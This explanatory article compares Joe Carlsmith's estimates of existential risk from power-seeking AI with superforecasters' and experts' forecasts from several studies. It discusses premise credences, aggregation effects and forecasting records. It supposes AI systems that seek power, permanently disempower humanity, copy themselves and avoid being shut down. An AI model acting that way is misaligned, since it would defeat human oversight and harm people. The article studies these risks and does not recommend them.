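Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters almost the same questions that the twelve reviewers answered. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paid for it through a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their credences independently. They then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could revise their answers in a final round in May 2023.

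Carlsmith published both sets of answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters' figures here are medians, except in the row of products.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
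| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall risk by 2070, as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Because more people took part in the later round, the changes between the two rounds don't show how far debate changed anyone's mind.

### Where they part from Carlsmith

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises and far more optimistic about each of the last three. Their credences in the first three multiply to about 42%, twice his 21%. Their credences in the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with almost 25% for his. Replacing only his first three credences with theirs would raise his total risk estimate to about 10%, and replacing only his last three would lower it to about 0.1%.

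Most of the superforecasters therefore expected people to become able to build APS systems, to want them, and to find safe ones much harder to make. But they gave only a 25% chance that such systems would then do a trillion dollars of damage, and if that happened, only a 5% chance that humanity would be permanently disempowered. The last estimate matters most, since it is an eighth of Carlsmith's.

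The individual answers from 2022 show the same split. Twenty of the 21 forecasters gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's credences in the first three premises gives a median of 20.7%, almost exactly Carlsmith's 20.8%. For the last three, the median is 1.1%, and none of the twenty reached his figure.

The forecasters' credences in the timelines premise ranged from 5% to 91.5%, but this had little effect on the overall risk obtained by multiplying each forecaster's six credences. If all twenty had been certain of the premise and changed nothing else, the median of those products would have risen only from 0.14% to 0.35%. The forecaster who answered 5% gave other credences that imply a 2.4% risk if APS systems become feasible, which is higher than the figure for fifteen of the other nineteen.

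The forecasters classed as AI experts had higher medians than the others for timelines (75% against 60%) and for alignment difficulty (65% against 40%). But their median product was lower, at about 0.02% against 0.26%, because several of them gave the later premises almost no chance. One put disempowerment and catastrophe at 0.1% each, and another put high-impact failures at 0.001%.

The superforecasters' median for alignment difficulty was above Carlsmith's 40% in both rounds. Of the twenty people who gave a number in 2022, twelve were above 40%, three matched it and five were below. Some summaries wrongly report that the superforecasters thought alignment would be easier than Carlsmith did. An automated summary under his post on the Effective Altruism Forum made this mistake, and a reader corrected it. Longterm Wiki lists their credence in alignment difficulty as 25%, but that is their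 May 2023 figure for high-impact failures.

### Why the medians don't multiply to the total

In May 2023 the six medians multiplied to 0.2%, but the median answer for the overall risk was 1%. In 2022 the product was higher than the stated risk, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. Neither gap means that anyone made an arithmetic mistake.

Multiplying the median answers for each premise can give a different result from the median of people's own products, because the person in the middle on one premise may be at an extreme on another. Suppose three people assess two premises. One gives them 90% and 10%, another 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median product is 9%. Multiplying medians can also give too low a figure. If the answers are 90% and 20%, 20% and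 90%, and 20% and 20%, the medians multiply to 4%, while the median product is 18%.

Some individuals also gave a total risk that differed from the product of their own six credences. One AI expert put the total at 15%, though their credences multiply to 0.4%. Another put it at 5%, though theirs multiply to less than 0.01%. A third forecaster's total was 12%, lower than the product of 16%.

Because of worries about the multiple-stage fallacy, Good Judgment asked each forecaster whether the product of their six premise probabilities differed from the probability they would have given directly. A large difference could be a sign of the fallacy, but it could also mean that the forecaster's direct estimate included catastrophes in which not all six premises hold.

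The 1% figure therefore better summarizes what the superforecasters as a group believed about the total risk. The medians for the separate premises are more useful for seeing where they disagreed with Carlsmith.

### APS systems and AGI

Good Judgment also asked when AGI would exist. In May 2023 the median superforecaster gave it a 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI.

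These answers can both be right, since the definition of APS is usually easier to meet than that of AGI and the timelines premise doesn't require anyone to build the system. If any AGI would also count as an APS system, the superforecasters' answers imply that half of the futures with feasible APS systems by 2070 would have no AGI by then. Carlsmith accepted that the two numbers were compatible but wasn't sure that the difference in definitions justified such a large gap.

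Part of the superforecasters' optimism about the later premises might come from picturing weaker systems than Carlsmith did, but a rough calculation suggests that this can't explain all of it. If they thought that only AGI could cause the catastrophe, their 1% total would be the product of a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 2.5% risk if it arrived. That risk is still less than a third of Carlsmith's 7.9%. On a logarithmic scale, timelines would account for about 30% of the difference between his total and theirs, and later premises for the rest. The 30% is probably too high, because the calculation compares their forecast for AGI with his forecast for APS systems, which should be easier to build.

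One AI expert found "strategic awareness" so ambiguous that they answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions. Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers before calculating the 2022 medians. The averages include 91.5% for timelines and 0.054% for high-impact failures. These averages are hard to interpret because they aren't the expert's credences under either definition. The product of the six premise averages is about 0.005%, while the average for overall risk was 0.1%.

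The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. Beckstead, who made the same assumption about when AGI arrives, gave 15% for the Future Fund. He and the superforecasters both gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, so they disagreed more about what AGI would do than about whether it would arrive this century.

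The same people put the risk from power-seeking AI at only 1%, but the 6% allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen, assumes more capable systems, and didn't require anyone to work through six premises. Multiplying the 6% by their 40% for AGI gives a total of 2.4%. For a reader who cares about catastrophe at any date, this is probably a better figure than the 1% for comparing the superforecasters with people who expect a disaster.

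### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith had read the written reviews, and their arguments hadn't changed his mind much. He was also unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He already knew that many other thoughtful people thought AI risk was lower than he did, so low estimates from another group didn't surprise him much.

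Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat, since high estimates from the superforecasters would have raised it. But he thought he would have said beforehand that lower estimates were more likely, which limits the size of the change. He also gave some weight to financial markets and academic economists, who generally don't seem to expect explosive growth from AI.

Carlsmith was particularly reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the catastrophe premise, because whether permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of ethics, on which good forecasters have no obvious advantage. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is over the two premises before it, which are predictions about events.

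Carlsmith acknowledged a weakness in his reliance on the written arguments. People often agree about which considerations matter but disagree about how much weight each deserves. Good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they weigh them, in which case their numbers would contain evidence that their reviews don't.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

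The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The institute reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the AI experts put it at 3%.

A survey after the tournament lets us separate timelines from later steps. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would.

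| Median answer | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' probability of AGI was about one and a half times the superforecasters', but their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 given AGI was six times as high. Multiplying each group's two answers gives 1.2% for the experts and 0.13% for the superforecasters, and the difference in timelines accounts for roughly a fifth of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The groups disagreed much less about the risk by 2200, so they disagreed partly about how soon after AGI a disaster would come.

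The 13% is also much lower than the 40% that Good Judgment's forecasters gave for AGI by the same year, even though both groups were superforecasters and answered within about six months of each other. Superforecasters therefore have no single view on AGI to compare with Carlsmith's.

Even within the tournament, forecasts varied widely with the wording of the question. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the timelines results with the institute, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. They expected "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test and do well on three other tests, by 2060. They gave a 3.8% chance that transformative AI, which the survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year, would arrive by 2070.

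Carlsmith said that superforecasters gave lower estimates than his even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. One participant in the tournament disputed this, writing that their group had hardly argued at all. The institute's next study tested whether more time and argument would reduce disagreement.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were all experts, referred by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

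The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

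The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith would also count a world in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
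| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI becomes the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes a severe outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| AI causes a severe outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| AI causes a severe outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome over the whole thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. A severe outcome could be extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

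The two groups agreed that highly capable AI would probably arrive this century, which is the closest thing in the study to the timelines premise. But they disagreed by 405 years about when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species.

The sceptics explained that delay by saying that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that businesses would take a long time to adopt AI. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. In Carlsmith's scheme, slow deployment lowers the probability of the high-impact failures and disempowerment premises, not the timelines premise.

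The researchers also found that the groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. The first question is close to the alignment difficulty premise, and the other two relate mainly to disempowerment. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

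A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first point the group itself had made, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Soares had made much the same complaint about Carlsmith's six premises.

The participants looked for events before 2030 that might bring their estimates closer together. The best candidate was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning whether there had been such a finding was expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

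*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked eight superforecasters which future events would tell them most about the risk of extinction. The most informative was AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 without an effective response. Experts also learned a lot from questions about concrete harm, but they were more interested than the superforecasters in whether researchers had managed to align AI. The samples were very small, but the result fits the Good Judgment numbers, since people who already think alignment is probably hard have more to learn from seeing whether society can contain the failures.

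### How well superforecasters have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of the tournament's short-range predictions with outcomes on four measures of AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% chance, and the AI experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

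Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Both groups overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

The record is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' older dates for AGI, which they have since changed. In the institute's 2026 panel, their median date was three years earlier than the experts'. The record is a weaker reason to doubt the 1% estimate from Good Judgment's forecasters, because they had already given the timelines premise 80%. Raising that to 100% without changing their other estimates would increase the total only to 1.25%.

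Their credences in the later premises are harder to check. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't favour either the worried or the unworried. But people who underestimated what AI could do in mathematics may also have underestimated what it could do against human opposition. If so, their 5% for disempowerment would be too low, and correcting it would change their total risk estimate far more than another revision to their timelines.
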